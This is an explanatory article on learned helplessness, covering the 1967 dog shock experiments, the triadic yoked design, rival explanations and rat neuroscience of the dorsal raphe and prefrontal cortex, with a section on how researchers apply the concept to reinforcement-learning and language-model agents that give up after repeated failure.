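# Learned helplessness after uncontrollable failure: the original account, its neuroscientific revision, and AI agents that give up

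## What counts as control and as giving up

In psychology, learned helplessness occurs when an animal or a person experiences unpleasant events that no action can influence, and afterwards does badly at a different task that can be solved, often by giving up. In 1967 the psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier attributed this failure in dogs to the lack of control, and in 2016 they reversed their explanation. More recently, researchers have also applied the term to programs that learn from reward and to language models that stop working on a problem after repeated failure.

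The name "learned helplessness" implies that the subject learned something, which was later disputed. A more neutral term, "the helplessness effect", refers only to the finding that a lack of control over earlier events, and not the events themselves, causes later failure on a solvable task. It leaves open whether the subject learned anything, and if so, what.

### Four ways to stop trying

A dog that lies still on an electrified floor, even though jumping a low barrier would end the shock, may have come to believe that nothing it does makes a difference. Such a belief comes from experience, and other experience could in principle correct it.

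The stillness could also be an unlearned reaction. Researchers who study reward and punishment describe a Pavlovian bias, a pull toward passivity when a cue predicts punishment. According to *Transcranial direct-current stimulation enhances Pavlovian tendencies during intermittent loss of control*, this bias depends only on what the cue predicts, not on what acting would achieve. The dog may have had to learn what the cue means, but it would not have had to learn to keep still in response.

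The dog may instead have lost an ability. It may be unable to jump, or it may jump but be unable to learn that the jump worked. In *Learned Helplessness*, Maier and Seligman (1976) describe an early rival to their explanation that was of this type. It held that inescapable shock uses up a chemical in the nervous system that the animal needs to move enough to escape.

Finally, stopping may be a sensible decision. If jumping is tiring and has never worked, a dog that saves its strength does better than one that keeps jumping. *Internality and the internalisation of failure* explains more generally that an uncontrollable environment is not worth exploring, because an agent cannot reliably exploit what it finds there.

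These four causes can overlap. The belief and the sensible decision may even be the same state of mind, since both rest on an estimate that acting is not worthwhile and differ only in whether the evidence supports that estimate in the subject's current situation. The list is also incomplete. Some critics in the 1970s thought that shocked animals had learned a response, such as holding still, that interfered with escaping. But most of the debate about helplessness, in animals and in machines, is about which of the four causes is at work.

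### Control as a difference between two probabilities

The belief and the sensible decision both depend on whether acting helps, which needs a definition. The obvious measure is how often the outcome follows the action. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, call this contiguity and say that behaviorists in the 1960s thought it was the only thing an animal could learn from.

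Contiguity can mislead badly. Suppose a rat receives a series of shocks and has a lever to press. On trials when it presses, the shock ends within five seconds 80% of the time. That looks like a lever that works. But suppose the shock also ends within five seconds on 80% of the trials when the rat leaves the lever alone. Then pressing does nothing. If the shock ends that quickly on only 20% of the trials without a press, pressing does a great deal. The presses have the same success rate in both cases, so the difference has to come from the trials without one. Contingency takes both kinds of trial into account:

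contingency = P(outcome given the action) − P(outcome without the action)

For the useless lever the figure is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, and for the useful one it is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Maier and Seligman drew the two probabilities as the axes of a square. At the point (1.0, 0), the outcome follows every response and never occurs without one, so the contingency is 1. At (0.5, 0.2), the contingency is 0.3. At (0, 1.0), the outcome occurs only when the subject withholds the response, so the contingency is −1. This is also complete control, because the subject can produce the outcome by not responding. The subject has no control along the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal.

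A subject has control over an outcome when at least one action it could take changes the outcome's probability, and the outcome is uncontrollable when no such action exists. Experimenters can't test every action a rat might take, so they design the experiment so that something other than the rat's behavior ends the shock.

A contingency can also fall while the action remains just as effective. If pressing the lever still ends the shock 80% of the time, but the shock now ends by itself on 60% of trials without a press instead of 20%, the contingency drops from 0.6 to 0.2. This is called contingency degradation. An agent that acts because of what its action causes should then stop responding, according to *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*.

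Under this definition, an animal can learn whether it has control only by sometimes responding and sometimes not. A rat that always presses a lever never finds out what would have happened without the press. If a rat has stopped pressing and the lever starts to work, it won't discover the change. A rat that correctly inferred that pressing was useless can therefore stay passive after this is no longer true, without any mistake in reasoning.

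Control in this sense is a fact about the subject's surroundings, and the subject may be wrong about it. Maier and Seligman therefore included an intermediate step in their theory, in which information about whether actions affect outcomes leads to an expectation, and the expectation leads to behavior. A subject can experience uncontrollable events without coming to expect that its actions will have no effect, and a person can form that expectation without experiencing any such events, after being told that nothing will help.

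Having control does not necessarily make action worthwhile. Suppose relief is worth 10 units to the rat and the effort of a press takes away 1. With a contingency of 0.6, pressing gains 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 units per trial on average. With a contingency of 0.05, it loses half a unit, so the rat should stop even though it has control by the strict definition. *Internality and the internalisation of failure* allows for this with a looser definition of controllability, the extent to which the available actions lead to desired outcomes quickly and reliably enough and without using too many resources. The helplessness experiments are based on the strict definition.

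### The triadic design

If animals fail at a task after uncontrollable shocks, the cause might be pain or exhaustion rather than the lack of control. To separate these explanations, Seligman and Maier used the triadic design, which has three groups. Subjects in the group with control can end each event, such as a shock, by some action. Each subject in the yoked group is paired with one in the group with control and receives the same events at the same times and for the same duration, but nothing it does affects them. The untouched group receives none of these events. Later, all three groups face the same new task, which has a solution.

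| Groups compared | What differed earlier | What a later difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| With control and yoked | Only whether actions affected the events | An effect of control |
| With control and untouched | Exposure to the events, together with control over them | Whatever the events do to a subject that controls them |
| Yoked and untouched | Exposure to the events, together with the lack of control | An effect of the events, of the lack of control, or of both |

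A helplessness effect requires the yoked group to do worse than the group with control, so a study that compares only yoked and untouched subjects cannot show one. Many effects of shock are the same with and without control. Baratta and colleagues point out that inescapable and escapable shock both reduce rats' liking for sugar water and their daily running. The hormonal stress response does not depend on control either. Without the group that has control, a researcher could mistake any of these effects for helplessness. Job (1987), in *Learned helplessness in chickens*, remarked that studies of helplessness in animals had often lacked the full design.

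Yoking has its own weakness, which the psychologist Russell Church identified in 1964. Job explains it with a simplified case in which some animals are sensitive to shock and others are not. A sensitive animal with control ends its shocks quickly, while an insensitive one lets them run. A sensitive animal yoked to an insensitive partner therefore gets long shocks and feels them keenly, a combination that never occurs in the group with control. Sensitivity may also vary from moment to moment within one animal, and only the animal with control can respond faster when the shock hurts more. Either way, the yoked group could do worse because the shocks suited it less well, rather than because of anything it had learned or failed to learn about control. Using more animals would not help, since the bias always runs in the same direction.

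Maier and Seligman dismissed the objection in a footnote, arguing that in their experiments the yoked group is the experimental group and the others are the controls. That reply seems too quick, because calling the yoked animals the experimental group does not make the shocks fit them better. The misfit may not matter much in practice, but the only way to remove it altogether is to give both members of a pair the same sensitivities to begin with. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, does this with identical copies of one computer model. Chance differences still arise between the copies once training starts, but they don't systematically favor either copy.

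### Two accounts of one pattern

According to the original account, which Seligman and Maier developed between 1967 and 1976, a subject exposed to uncontrollable events learns that outcomes do not depend on its actions and expects the same in other situations. This expectation makes the subject less motivated to try and slow to learn that an action has begun to work.

According to the revised account of 2016, called default passivity, prolonged adversity produces passivity without any learning. A subject with control learns that its actions matter, and this learning suppresses the passivity, both at the time and in later adversity.

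The triadic design cannot distinguish the original account from the revised one. Suppose that in a later task the group that received no shocks succeeds on 90% of trials, the group with control over the shocks on 90%, and the yoked group on 30%. On the original account, the shocks themselves had no effect, and learning that they were uncontrollable lowered the yoked group's success rate by 60 percentage points. On the revised account, the shocks lowered the rate by 60 points in both groups that received them, and having control raised it again by the same amount. These two effects may cancel in the group with control, even though it was natural to suppose that only the yoked group had been affected, since only its results differed from those of the group that received no shocks.

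### Learning agents

In computer science, an agent is a system that acts over a number of steps, and what it meets at each step depends partly on what it did before. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. Reward is a number that scores how well things went, and it doesn't have to feel good. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy so that the actions that led to more reward become more likely. Policy revision is a change in what an agent does because its evidence about which actions bring reward has changed. The dog that sensibly stops jumping has revised its policy, and so has the dog that starts again when jumping begins to work.

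A language model is a program trained to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to run code or search the web, and read the results. Experience can affect an agent through its weights or its context. The weights are numbers inside the model that are set during training and stay fixed during ordinary use. The context is the text the model is currently processing, which may include a record of its own failed attempts.

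Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, use a fresh conversation to distinguish in-context states, which disappear there and leave the model itself unchanged, from lasting states, which survive because they are stored in the weights. But an agent that keeps notes and reads them at the start of every session could seem discouraged for weeks without any change to its weights. Removing the notes would settle which kind of state it is. Researchers have no comparable way to remove a rat's experience of the previous day while leaving the rat otherwise unchanged.

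Schulz and Scheuber also separate abilities from dispositions. An ability is what an agent can do or learn when the situation calls for it, and a disposition is what it tends to do with its abilities intact. One can test whether a silent language model can still solve a problem by asking it to, and test a reinforcement learner by offering it a reward. Of the four causes of giving up, lost ability clearly belongs in the first category and the sensible decision in the second. The original account of helplessness includes both, because the weakened motive to try is a disposition, while slowness to learn that an action works is a reduced ability to learn.

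The definition of control applies to machines with one change. Maier and Seligman wrote of something the subject can do or refrain from doing. For Schulz, a model has control whenever its rewards depend on its answers, even if the experimenter fixed those answers in advance. Control then depends on how reward is tied to behavior, and the subject need not have been able to act otherwise. Machine experiments still need a proper comparison. A copy that skipped the bad experience can show that the experience changed the model. To show that the lack of control changed it, Schulz and Scheuber require a copy that took the same actions and received the same rewards, differing only in whether the rewards depended on the actions.

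Unlike a rat, a language model has learned from text in which many people fail repeatedly and lose heart, so it may write like someone giving up because such stories usually continue that way. Schulz and Scheuber consider this kind of extrapolation the most serious alternative explanation whenever someone claims that a language model shares a psychological process with people.

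## The dog experiments of 1967 and the first explanation

The helplessness effect first appeared as an obstacle to a different experiment. In the mid-1960s, Richard Solomon's laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania was testing a theory of how animals learn to avoid a shock that follows a warning signal. According to this theory, the animal comes to fear the signal and jumps to escape it, rather than the shock. If so, a dog that had learned to jump at one signal should also jump at any other signal it feared, even one it had encountered only in another apparatus.

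According to Maier, Peterson and Schwartz in *From Helplessness to Hope*, the graduate students Russell Leaf and Bruce Overmier meant to test this by pairing a signal with shock and then teaching the dogs to jump. The dogs often failed to learn, and often did not even escape a shock that had already started. Leaf and Overmier got around the problem by teaching the jump first. But Seligman and Maier, who were also graduate students, thought the dogs' failure might be more interesting than the theory. They thought the dogs might have been harmed because nothing they did while learning to fear the signal had any effect on the shock.

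### Failure in a second apparatus

In *Effects of Inescapable Shock upon Subsequent Escape and Avoidance Responding*, Overmier and Seligman (1967) set out to produce the failure deliberately. On the first day they strapped each dog into a cloth hammock, with its legs hanging through holes, and taped electrodes to its hind feet. In the standard treatment the dog received 64 five-second shocks, about 90 seconds apart and without warning.

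A day later the dog had ten trials in a shuttle box, which has two compartments with a shoulder-high barrier between them. Each trial began when the lights dimmed. A dog that jumped the barrier within ten seconds avoided the shock. Otherwise the floor delivered a shock until the dog jumped or 50 seconds passed.

Dogs without earlier shock barked, ran and jumped until they got across, and they crossed faster the next time. Dogs from the hammock began much the same way but soon fell silent, stopped struggling and took the shock. They were able to jump, since some of them cleared the barrier between trials or at the end of the session, when jumping let them out of the box.

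Overmier and Seligman had eight dogs in each group, so one dog is 12.5% of a group and each group had 80 trials in all:

| Treatment on the first day | Dogs that never escaped | Failures in 80 trials |
|---|---|---|
| No shock | 12.5% | 16 |
| 64 shocks of 5 seconds | 62.5% | 68 |
| 640 shocks of 0.5 seconds | 50% | 55 |
| 64 shocks of 0.5 seconds | 37.5% | 42 |
| 64 shocks of 5 seconds, with a stronger shock in the shuttle box | 25% | 54 |
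| Paralysis without shock | 0% | 13 |
| Paralysis and 64 shocks of 5 seconds | 37.5% | 47 |

The last three groups served to test two explanations that other researchers had already offered. One was that the dogs had got used to shock and no longer minded it enough to jump. Overmier and Seligman therefore raised the current in the shuttle box from 4.5 to 6.5 milliamperes, close to the level at which a dog's muscles lock. They found no significant improvement and concluded that the stronger shock had not helped. It may have helped somewhat, since two of eight dogs never escaped, compared with five of eight at the usual strength. But the dogs given the stronger shock still failed more than three times as often as dogs that had never been in the hammock, so habituation can explain at most part of the failure.

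The other explanation was that the dogs had learned a movement or posture that eased the shock in the hammock, and repeated it in the shuttle box, where it interfered with jumping. To rule this out, Overmier and Seligman paralyzed some dogs with curare and kept them breathing artificially during the shocks. These dogs could not have learned any movement, yet a day later they failed to escape much more often than dogs given the drug without the shocks.

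A last experiment varied the delay between the initial shocks and the escape test. After 24 hours, half the dogs never escaped. After 48, 72 or 144 hours, only one in eight failed to escape at all, the same proportion as among dogs that had not been shocked before the test.

Overmier and Seligman suggested "learned 'helplessness'" as the cause. But none of their dogs could end the shocks in the hammock, so they had no evidence yet that control mattered. Maier and colleagues later credited this paper with comparing escapable and inescapable shock, but that comparison came in the next paper.

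### The same shocks with and without control

In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) added a group of dogs that could end the shocks. Each dog in the hammock now had a panel on either side of its head. Pressing a panel during a shock ended it for eight dogs but did nothing for eight yoked dogs. Another eight never went into the hammock. The dogs with control learned to end each shock with a single press, while the yoked dogs typically stopped pressing after about 30 of the 64 shocks.

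In the shuttle box the next day, six of the eight yoked dogs (75%) failed to escape on at least nine of the ten trials. Only one of the untreated dogs (12.5%) and none of the dogs with control did that badly. On average, the yoked dogs failed on 7.25 trials, the dogs with control on 2.63 and the untreated dogs on 2.25. The groups were small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If control had made no difference and six of the 16 shocked dogs were going to fail anyway, all six would have been in the yoked group about once in 286 times.

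A week later, Seligman and Maier put the six dogs back in the shuttle box for ten more trials, and five of them failed every one.

Later descriptions have simplified the yoking. Maier and Seligman themselves wrote in 1976 that the yoked dogs had received shocks identical in number, duration and pattern to those of the dogs with control. In 1967, however, they had made each yoked shock last as long as the dogs with control took, on average, to end the corresponding shock. All eight yoked dogs therefore got the same series instead of each being matched to a partner. The shocks grew shorter as the dogs with control learned to press, and totaled 226 seconds.

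Seligman and Maier also dropped two dogs from the group with control because these dogs had not learned to end the shocks. Dogs that are slow to learn in the hammock might be slow in the shuttle box too, so leaving them out could have made control look more beneficial than it was. In a footnote, Seligman and Maier reported that one of the two later escaped normally and that the other was too ill to test. This is not very reassuring, because they tested the healthy dog after 48 hours, by which time Overmier and Seligman's dogs had recovered anyway. Even if both dogs had failed, though, only two of ten dogs with control would have failed, compared with six of eight without it.

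### Church's objection

Averaging the shocks changes but does not remove the problem Church identified, that a yoked animal's shocks are poorly matched to its own sensitivity. Suppose a sensitive dog would end a shock after two seconds and an insensitive one after five. Yoked to a single partner, the sensitive dog might get the five-second shocks. With averaging, it gets 3.5 seconds every time, which is less extreme but still longer than it would have chosen. Averaging protects sensitive dogs if only very long shocks harm them, but if the harm grows steadily with duration, the bias is as large as before.

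The half-second shocks in the earlier paper are better evidence against the objection. If duration and sensitivity explained the results, the dogs that received these shocks, 32 seconds in all, should have done better than the dogs with control, whose shocks averaged about 3.5 seconds each. Yet three of the eight dogs given half-second shocks never escaped, while every dog with control escaped at least twice. The two groups come from different experiments, but the same laboratory ran both with the same apparatus.

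Church's bias can produce false results in other kinds of experiments. In three experiments on 228 rabbits learning to blink, Cormier (1974) compared rabbits that could prevent a shock by blinking with yoked rabbits that could not. He concluded that mismatched shocks explained the whole difference between them. But he compared the rabbits while they were still receiving the shocks, whereas a helplessness experiment compares animals later, on a new task that is the same for all of them.

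Job tested the objection on a helplessness effect in chicks one or two days old. Nine chicks could end a shock by jumping onto a perch, and each had two yoked partners instead of one. A day later, the yoked chicks failed to escape on 53% of trials, the chicks with control on 21% and untreated chicks on 3%. If some harmful pattern of shock were to blame, two chicks that had received the same pattern should have performed about equally. The correlation between them was close to zero. That alone is weak evidence, since with nine pairs only a correlation above about 0.67 would have been statistically significant. But Job also found the effect in 16 of the 18 yoked chicks, when only about half should have been more sensitive than the chick controlling their shocks.

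Job did not test the version of the objection based on moment-to-moment changes in sensitivity, and such a bias remains possible in the dog experiments too. It would have to be large to explain six failures in one group and none in the other.

### Protection by earlier control

In their second experiment, Seligman and Maier tested whether earlier control over shock would protect dogs from the effects of inescapable shock. Nine dogs had ten trials in the shuttle box on the first day, 64 inescapable shocks in the hammock on the second and 30 more shuttle-box trials on the third. Nine others followed the same schedule but received no shocks in the hammock. A third group of nine received the inescapable shocks first and then had 40 trials in the shuttle box.

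Only the dogs that began with inescapable shock did badly, and they were still doing badly at the end of the 40 trials. The dogs that had escaped shock first did about as well as those that got no shock in the hammock, apart from a brief setback. This immunization had also made them press the panels in the hammock more than dogs without earlier experience did, even though pressing had no effect.

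Any shock in the shuttle box, escapable or not, might have protected the dogs, so Seligman and Maier later ran nine more. On the first day, these dogs got shocks in the shuttle box that they could not end by jumping. The shocks lasted as long, on average, as those of the dogs that could escape. In the hammock, the nine dogs pressed the panels less than the immunized dogs, and afterwards they did as badly as the dogs with no earlier experience.

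The immunized dogs still differed in a second way, because besides having had control, they had already learned the jump that the test required. Maier and Seligman acknowledged the problem in 1976 and described an unpublished experiment by Maier and a colleague, Rhoades, that avoided it. Rats first learned to end shocks by turning a small wheel with their paws, then received inescapable shocks in a tube, and finally had to run back and forth in a shuttle box. The wheel training partly protected them. Control alone therefore seems to give some immunity, and practicing the jump may have contributed to the dogs' fuller protection.

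### What the dogs were supposed to have learned

On the original account, both groups of dogs struggle when the shocks begin. A yoked dog turns its head and the shock happens to stop. The next time it turns its head, the shock continues, or the shock stops while the dog is doing something else. The dog comes to expect that relief is equally likely whatever it does. Since it makes a voluntary effort only when it expects the effort to help, it tries less and less. The shock in the shuttle box then brings back this expectation, even though the dog can now escape. Overmier and Seligman noted that little else could have carried the expectation over, since the two situations had only the experimenters, the shock and a background noise in common.

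This explains why the dogs stopped trying, which Maier and Seligman called the motivational deficit, but not why some went back to taking the shock after a successful jump. A dog without earlier shock may also sit through the first few trials, but it learns quickly after one successful jump. About a third of the dogs with earlier inescapable shock jumped successfully once and then stopped escaping. Maier and Seligman attributed this to a cognitive deficit, a difficulty in learning that a response has worked. In the hammock, many apparent connections between an action and relief had turned out to be coincidences, so one successful jump did little to convince the dog that jumping worked.

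To explain the emotional deficit, Seligman added an assumption in 1975. He proposed that a traumatic event causes fear, which lasts until the animal learns whether it can control the event. The fear then fades if the animal has control and turns into depression if it doesn't. The evidence on emotion was more mixed. In a well-known 1958 experiment, four monkeys that could prevent shocks by pressing a lever developed ulcers and died, while their yoked partners did not. But the experimenters had given control to the monkeys that started pressing first, which may already have been the most emotional animals. When the psychologist Jay Weiss assigned rats to the groups at random, the rats with control had fewer and milder ulcers than the yoked rats.

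Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968), in *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, defined helplessness as the learning itself and left open whether the dogs also felt helpless.

The account was less successful at explaining why individual dogs differed. Maier and Seligman counted about 150 dogs that had received inescapable shock between 1965 and 1969. Two thirds became helpless and the rest escaped normally, with nothing in between. About 5% of dogs that had received no shock in the laboratory also failed to escape. Maier and Seligman suspected that the differences came from the dogs' lives before the laboratory, with some dogs arriving already immunized and others already helpless. That is plausible, but nobody could check it because the dogs were mongrels of unknown history.

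### Had the dogs learned to keep still?

Seligman and Maier knew in 1967 that the dogs might have learned inactivity instead of helplessness. If keeping still made the shock hurt less, the relief would have rewarded the dogs for it. Other researchers later proposed similar explanations. Bracewell and Black suggested that the animals had learned not to struggle because struggling against the straps hurt. Anisman and Waller suggested that freezing becomes an animal's main reaction to shock when nothing else works.

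These proposals also explain why control matters, because an animal that can end the shock doesn't need to find a way to soften it. The paralyzed dogs seem to be evidence against explanations based on learned movement. Bracewell and Black answered that the dogs' brains might still have sent commands to move, and that shocks that happened to start or stop at the right moment could have strengthened some commands and weakened others. Maier and Seligman replied that nobody had shown that such accidental learning occurred, and that it might as easily have made the dogs better at jumping.

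Maier had already tried a more direct test in 1970, by teaching dogs to keep still. He placed panels about six millimeters from a dog's head, above it and on both sides, and the shock ended only after the dog had gone a set time without touching any of them. Shock makes a dog jerk its head, so the dog had to hold almost perfectly still. Afterwards these dogs were slow to learn the jump, which shows that a habit of stillness interferes with learning it. But all of them eventually learned it, whereas half of the dogs yoked to them never did in 12 days of testing. A critic could still say that inescapable shock teaches some other response that interferes even more, but would have to identify that response.

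Experiments on rats give stronger evidence for a difficulty in learning. A shocked rat runs across a shuttle box almost at once, usually even if it has previously received inescapable shock. The deficit appears when the rat has to cross twice to end the shock. Maier and Testa removed the deficit by switching the current off for one second after the first crossing, although the rats still had to run just as far. They also produced a deficit with a single crossing by letting the shock continue for a second after the rat had crossed. Both changes affected how clearly the rat could tell that its running had an effect, without making the running easier or harder.

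Maier and colleagues describe still later experiments in which animals could escape only by holding back a movement. Those that had earlier received uncontrollable shock kept moving and so failed to escape, although a habit of stillness would have helped them. Uncontrollable shock also often made animals less active, so reduced movement and poor learning both seem to be real effects, and a task that requires running or jumping cannot separate them.

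### Dragging the dogs to safety

If a dog stays put because it expects jumping to be useless, it won't find out by itself that jumping works, but being shown should cure it. Seligman, Maier and Geer worked with four dogs from the 1967 experiment that had failed in the shuttle box and failed again a week later. They removed the barrier, leaving only a low divider to step over, and called to the dog from the safe side. One of the four began to escape reliably after 20 of these trials.

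The other three did not move. The experimenters tied two long leashes to each dog and dragged it across to the safe side during the shock or the warning signal. The dogs needed 20, 35 and 50 forced crossings before they began to cross by themselves. The experimenters then raised the barrier back to shoulder height in stages. All four dogs escaped or avoided the shock on every trial after that, including trials several days later.

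All four dogs were completely cured, which shows that they had not lost the ability to jump or to learn. The reason for the cure is less clear, because Seligman and colleagues had no comparison dogs that they dragged back and forth without the crossing ending the shock. Being pulled across dozens of times might break a dog's habit of lying still or give it practice in crossing, whether or not it learns anything about control. The abrupt change in the four dogs' behavior is good evidence that the treatment works, but it does not show that the original account explains why.

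### Recovery in two days

The recovery after 48 hours remained the hardest fact to explain, because a dog that had learned something as important as its own helplessness should still have known it two days later.

Weiss, Howard Glazer and their colleagues thought this suggested a chemical cause. They proposed that severe shock uses up norepinephrine, which animals need for movement, and that animals recover when their norepinephrine is replenished. Weiss had found lower norepinephrine in rats after inescapable shock than after escapable shock, so the proposal could also explain the effect of control.

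If depletion was the cause, other ways of depleting norepinephrine should have the same effect. Swimming for a few minutes in water at 2 °C depletes it, and half an hour after such a swim, rats could hardly learn to escape in a shuttle box. A swim at 28 °C had no such effect. The deficit from the cold swim was gone after 48 hours, as in the dogs. Stress depletes norepinephrine less and less as it is repeated, and after 14 sessions of cold swimming or inescapable shock, Weiss's rats escaped well. This is hard to explain if each session further teaches the animal that it is helpless.

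Maier and Seligman's reply was mostly about dose and timing. Weiss had measured norepinephrine depletion in rats after shocks of at least three milliamperes, usually over 20 hours or more, while their own rats received one milliampere for about an hour. Maier and a colleague repeated the cold swim and found that its effect had vanished after 24 hours, when researchers normally test for helplessness. Rats just out of the cold water were limp and could barely right themselves, unlike the dogs and rats in helplessness experiments. Rats given 10 or 15 daily sessions of the milder shock still could not learn a difficult escape task. Forcing rats through the escape response cured them even after a drug had depleted their norepinephrine. Several of these results were unpublished and came from Maier's and Seligman's own laboratories, but together they make it unlikely that depletion caused the failures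 a day after moderate shock. Maier and Seligman accepted that depletion could explain what Weiss saw after very severe stress.

That did not explain why the dogs recovered. In 1970, Seligman and Groves had found that the effect was still present after a week if dogs had four sessions of inescapable shock instead of one, and that beagles raised in laboratory cages needed only two. Maier and Seligman suggested that after a single session, a dog's lifetime of memories of controlling things outweighs the new memory as it fades. Dogs raised in cages have fewer such memories. They thought this might also be why laboratory rats, in one experiment, still failed a week after a single session. They admitted that they had devised the explanation after the fact. Later, Maier, Coon and colleagues, in *The time course of learned helplessness, inactivity, and nociceptive deficits in rats*, found that rats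 too recovered within 48 hours, which undercut one of the findings the explanation was meant to cover.

The five dogs that failed again after a week do not show that one session in the hammock has lasting effects, because each had also been through the first test by then. A dog that failed all ten trials of that test received 500 seconds of shock, more than twice the 226 seconds it had received in the hammock. Seligman and Maier thought that inescapable shock might leave a temporary emotional exhaustion, which the shuttle box could bring back once the dog had suffered there. In 1976 they put the time course of the effect first on their list of unsolved problems. The later explanation, a temporary change in serotonin neurons, came from research on rat brains.

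## The rat experiments that traced the effect to the brain

Helplessness research soon moved from dogs to rats, at first to test the rival explanations based on learned movements. Rats also suited the later brain research, in which researchers had to inject drugs into regions a few millimeters across, measure brain chemistry during the shocks, and often kill the animals afterwards to examine their brains. One paper used 20 groups of rats for its behavioral experiments. These rats came from a commercial breeder, whereas the dogs used in the 1960s had unknown histories.

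### A wheel that ends the shock

The standard procedure comes from Maier's laboratory at the University of Colorado Boulder, and *Previous Experience with Behavioral Control over Stress* (Amat, Paul and colleagues, 2006) describes it in detail. A rat sits in a small plastic box with a wheel in front of it. Its tail extends through the back of the box, where the experimenters tape it to a rod and attach electrodes. About once a minute, 100 times in all, a shock starts for two rats in separate boxes. One rat can end the shock for both by turning its wheel with its paws. The other, called the yoked rat, has a locked wheel. A third group stays in its cages and gets no shocks.

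At first, a quarter turn ends the shock. After three quick successes in a row, the rat has to turn the wheel further, and the requirement can rise to four full turns. If the rat doesn't meet it within 30 seconds, the shock ends anyway and the requirement drops back to a quarter turn. These rules ensure that the rat has learned to turn the wheel and isn't just knocking it by accident.

A day later, the rats go into a shuttle box with an electrified floor. The main test is 25 trials in which a rat must cross to the other side and come back to end the shock. Earlier experiments had found a deficit on this task. Each trial stops after 30 seconds, so an average close to 30 means most of the group failed to escape.

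Unlike the yoked dogs of 1967, each yoked rat has its own partner and gets exactly the same shocks.

The experiments use shock because one animal can control it while another gets the identical shock without control. Maier, Amat and colleagues (2006), in *Behavioral control, the medial prefrontal cortex, and resilience*, explain that they know of no other unpleasant event that allows this. Losing a fight is stressful, for example, but an experimenter can't readily let one rat end the fight and give a second rat exactly the same defeat.

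### Too much serotonin

Uncontrollable shock makes rats both more fearful and worse at escaping, so Maier's laboratory looked for a brain region that could influence both. It settled on the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem. In rats, roughly a third of its about 30,000 neurons release serotonin, a chemical that changes how other neurons respond. Serotonin from the raphe increases fear when it reaches the amygdala and inhibits escape when it reaches the dorsal periaqueductal gray, a region of the midbrain. The raphe also sends serotonin to the dorsal striatum, which animals need to learn which actions work. Too much serotonin could therefore produce something like the deficits in emotion, motivation and learning that Maier and Seligman had described in 1976.

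To measure the raphe's activity, the researchers counted serotonin neurons containing Fos, a protein that neurons make after strong activation. They also measured serotonin in living rats by sampling the fluid around the cells every 20 minutes through a thin probe. By both measures, uncontrollable shocks activated the raphe much more than the same shocks did when rats could control them. In yoked rats, serotonin rose steeply and stayed high throughout the session. It also rose at first in rats with control, but according to *The Posterior Dorsal Medial Striatum and the Effects of Controllability during Stress*, it quickly returned to its starting level once they perceived that they had control.

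The early rise in both groups suggests that shock excites the raphe whether or not the rat can end it. Maier's laboratory found several regions that supply this excitation, including the lateral habenula, which responds to punishment and missed rewards, and the locus coeruleus, the brain's main source of norepinephrine. None was more active when the shock was uncontrollable. *Activation of a Habenulo–Raphe Circuit* later showed that the habenula's activity is necessary for the effects of uncontrollable shock, and that control does not reduce this activity. If the excitation is the same in both groups, something else must quiet the raphe in rats with control.

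The locus coeruleus also connects this account to Weiss's work on norepinephrine. When researchers blocked one type of norepinephrine receptor inside the raphe, uncontrollable shock no longer impaired escape or increased fear. Norepinephrine may therefore matter because it helps excite the serotonin cells, whereas Weiss proposed that a shortage of it caused the effect.

The raphe does more than produce helplessness. Nakamura (2013), in *The role of the dorsal raphé nucleus in reward-seeking behavior*, recorded from single raphe neurons in monkeys working for rewards. Some neurons fired more for large rewards and others for small ones. Nakamura also cites many studies in which stimulating the habenula suppressed serotonin neurons, the opposite of what one would expect from the rat experiments. Different groups of cells may respond differently, since control in the rat experiments affected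 the middle and rear of the nucleus but not the front.

More recent reviews have also moved away from treating serotonin as a single system. Yamamoto, Hirakata and Toda (2026), in *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression*, describe distinct groups of raphe cells whose connections with the habenula affect mood and motivation differently. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025), in *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, associate perceived control with more activity in the neighboring median raphe nucleus, which also produces serotonin. The claim that uncontrollable shock works through serotonin therefore applies to particular cells and the places they reach, not to the brain's overall serotonin level.

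### Blocking the raphe and activating it without shock

Researchers interfered with the raphe at each stage of the experiment to find out whether the difference in serotonin caused the rats' failure or was a side effect of whatever did. As Baratta and colleagues report, uncontrollable shock had none of its usual effects on later behavior if the researchers had destroyed the raphe beforehand. Quieting its serotonin cells only during the shocks also prevented the effects, and so did quieting them only during the test a day later. Researchers could also prevent the effects without touching the raphe, by destroying the serotonin fibers in the regions it supplies or by blocking a type of serotonin receptor during the test.

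Rats whose raphe was quieted during the test still escaped well. Their brains had worked normally during the earlier uncontrollable shocks, so they had every opportunity to learn that nothing they did mattered. If they had learned this, the knowledge alone did not stop them from escaping.

In rats that received no shock, activating the serotonin cells with a drug had the same effects on behavior as uncontrollable shock. This is hard for the original account to explain, because these rats had no experience from which they could have learned that they were helpless. But triggering the last steps of a process artificially doesn't show how it normally begins. In shocked rats, an expectation of helplessness might still activate the raphe. The experiments on the prefrontal cortex tested where the difference between the two groups comes from.

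### Silencing and activating the prefrontal cortex

To tell whether a shock is controllable, a brain region must receive information about when the rat moves and when the shock stops, and relate the two. The raphe is small and lacks the necessary sensory and motor inputs. Almost all its direct input from the cortex comes from the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. The prefrontal cells are excitatory, but in the raphe they connect mainly to cells that inhibit the serotonin neurons, so prefrontal activity makes the serotonin neurons fire less.

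In *Medial prefrontal cortex determines how stressor controllability affects behavior* (2005), José Amat, Michael Baratta and colleagues silenced this region during the shocks by injecting muscimol, a drug that imitates the brain's main inhibitory chemical. Rats with control still learned to end their shocks by turning the wheel as well as they did without the drug. But a day later they failed to escape in the shuttle box and were as fearful as yoked rats. Their raphe had also been as active during the shocks as that of the yoked rats.

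Muscimol did not make the yoked rats any worse at escaping. The escape test alone is weak evidence of this, because rats that already fail most trials cannot do much worse before the 30-second limit. The serotonin measurements had no such limit, and there too silencing the prefrontal cortex mattered only for rats with control. The drug also did not impair rats that had received no shocks, so it had not simply damaged the ability to escape.

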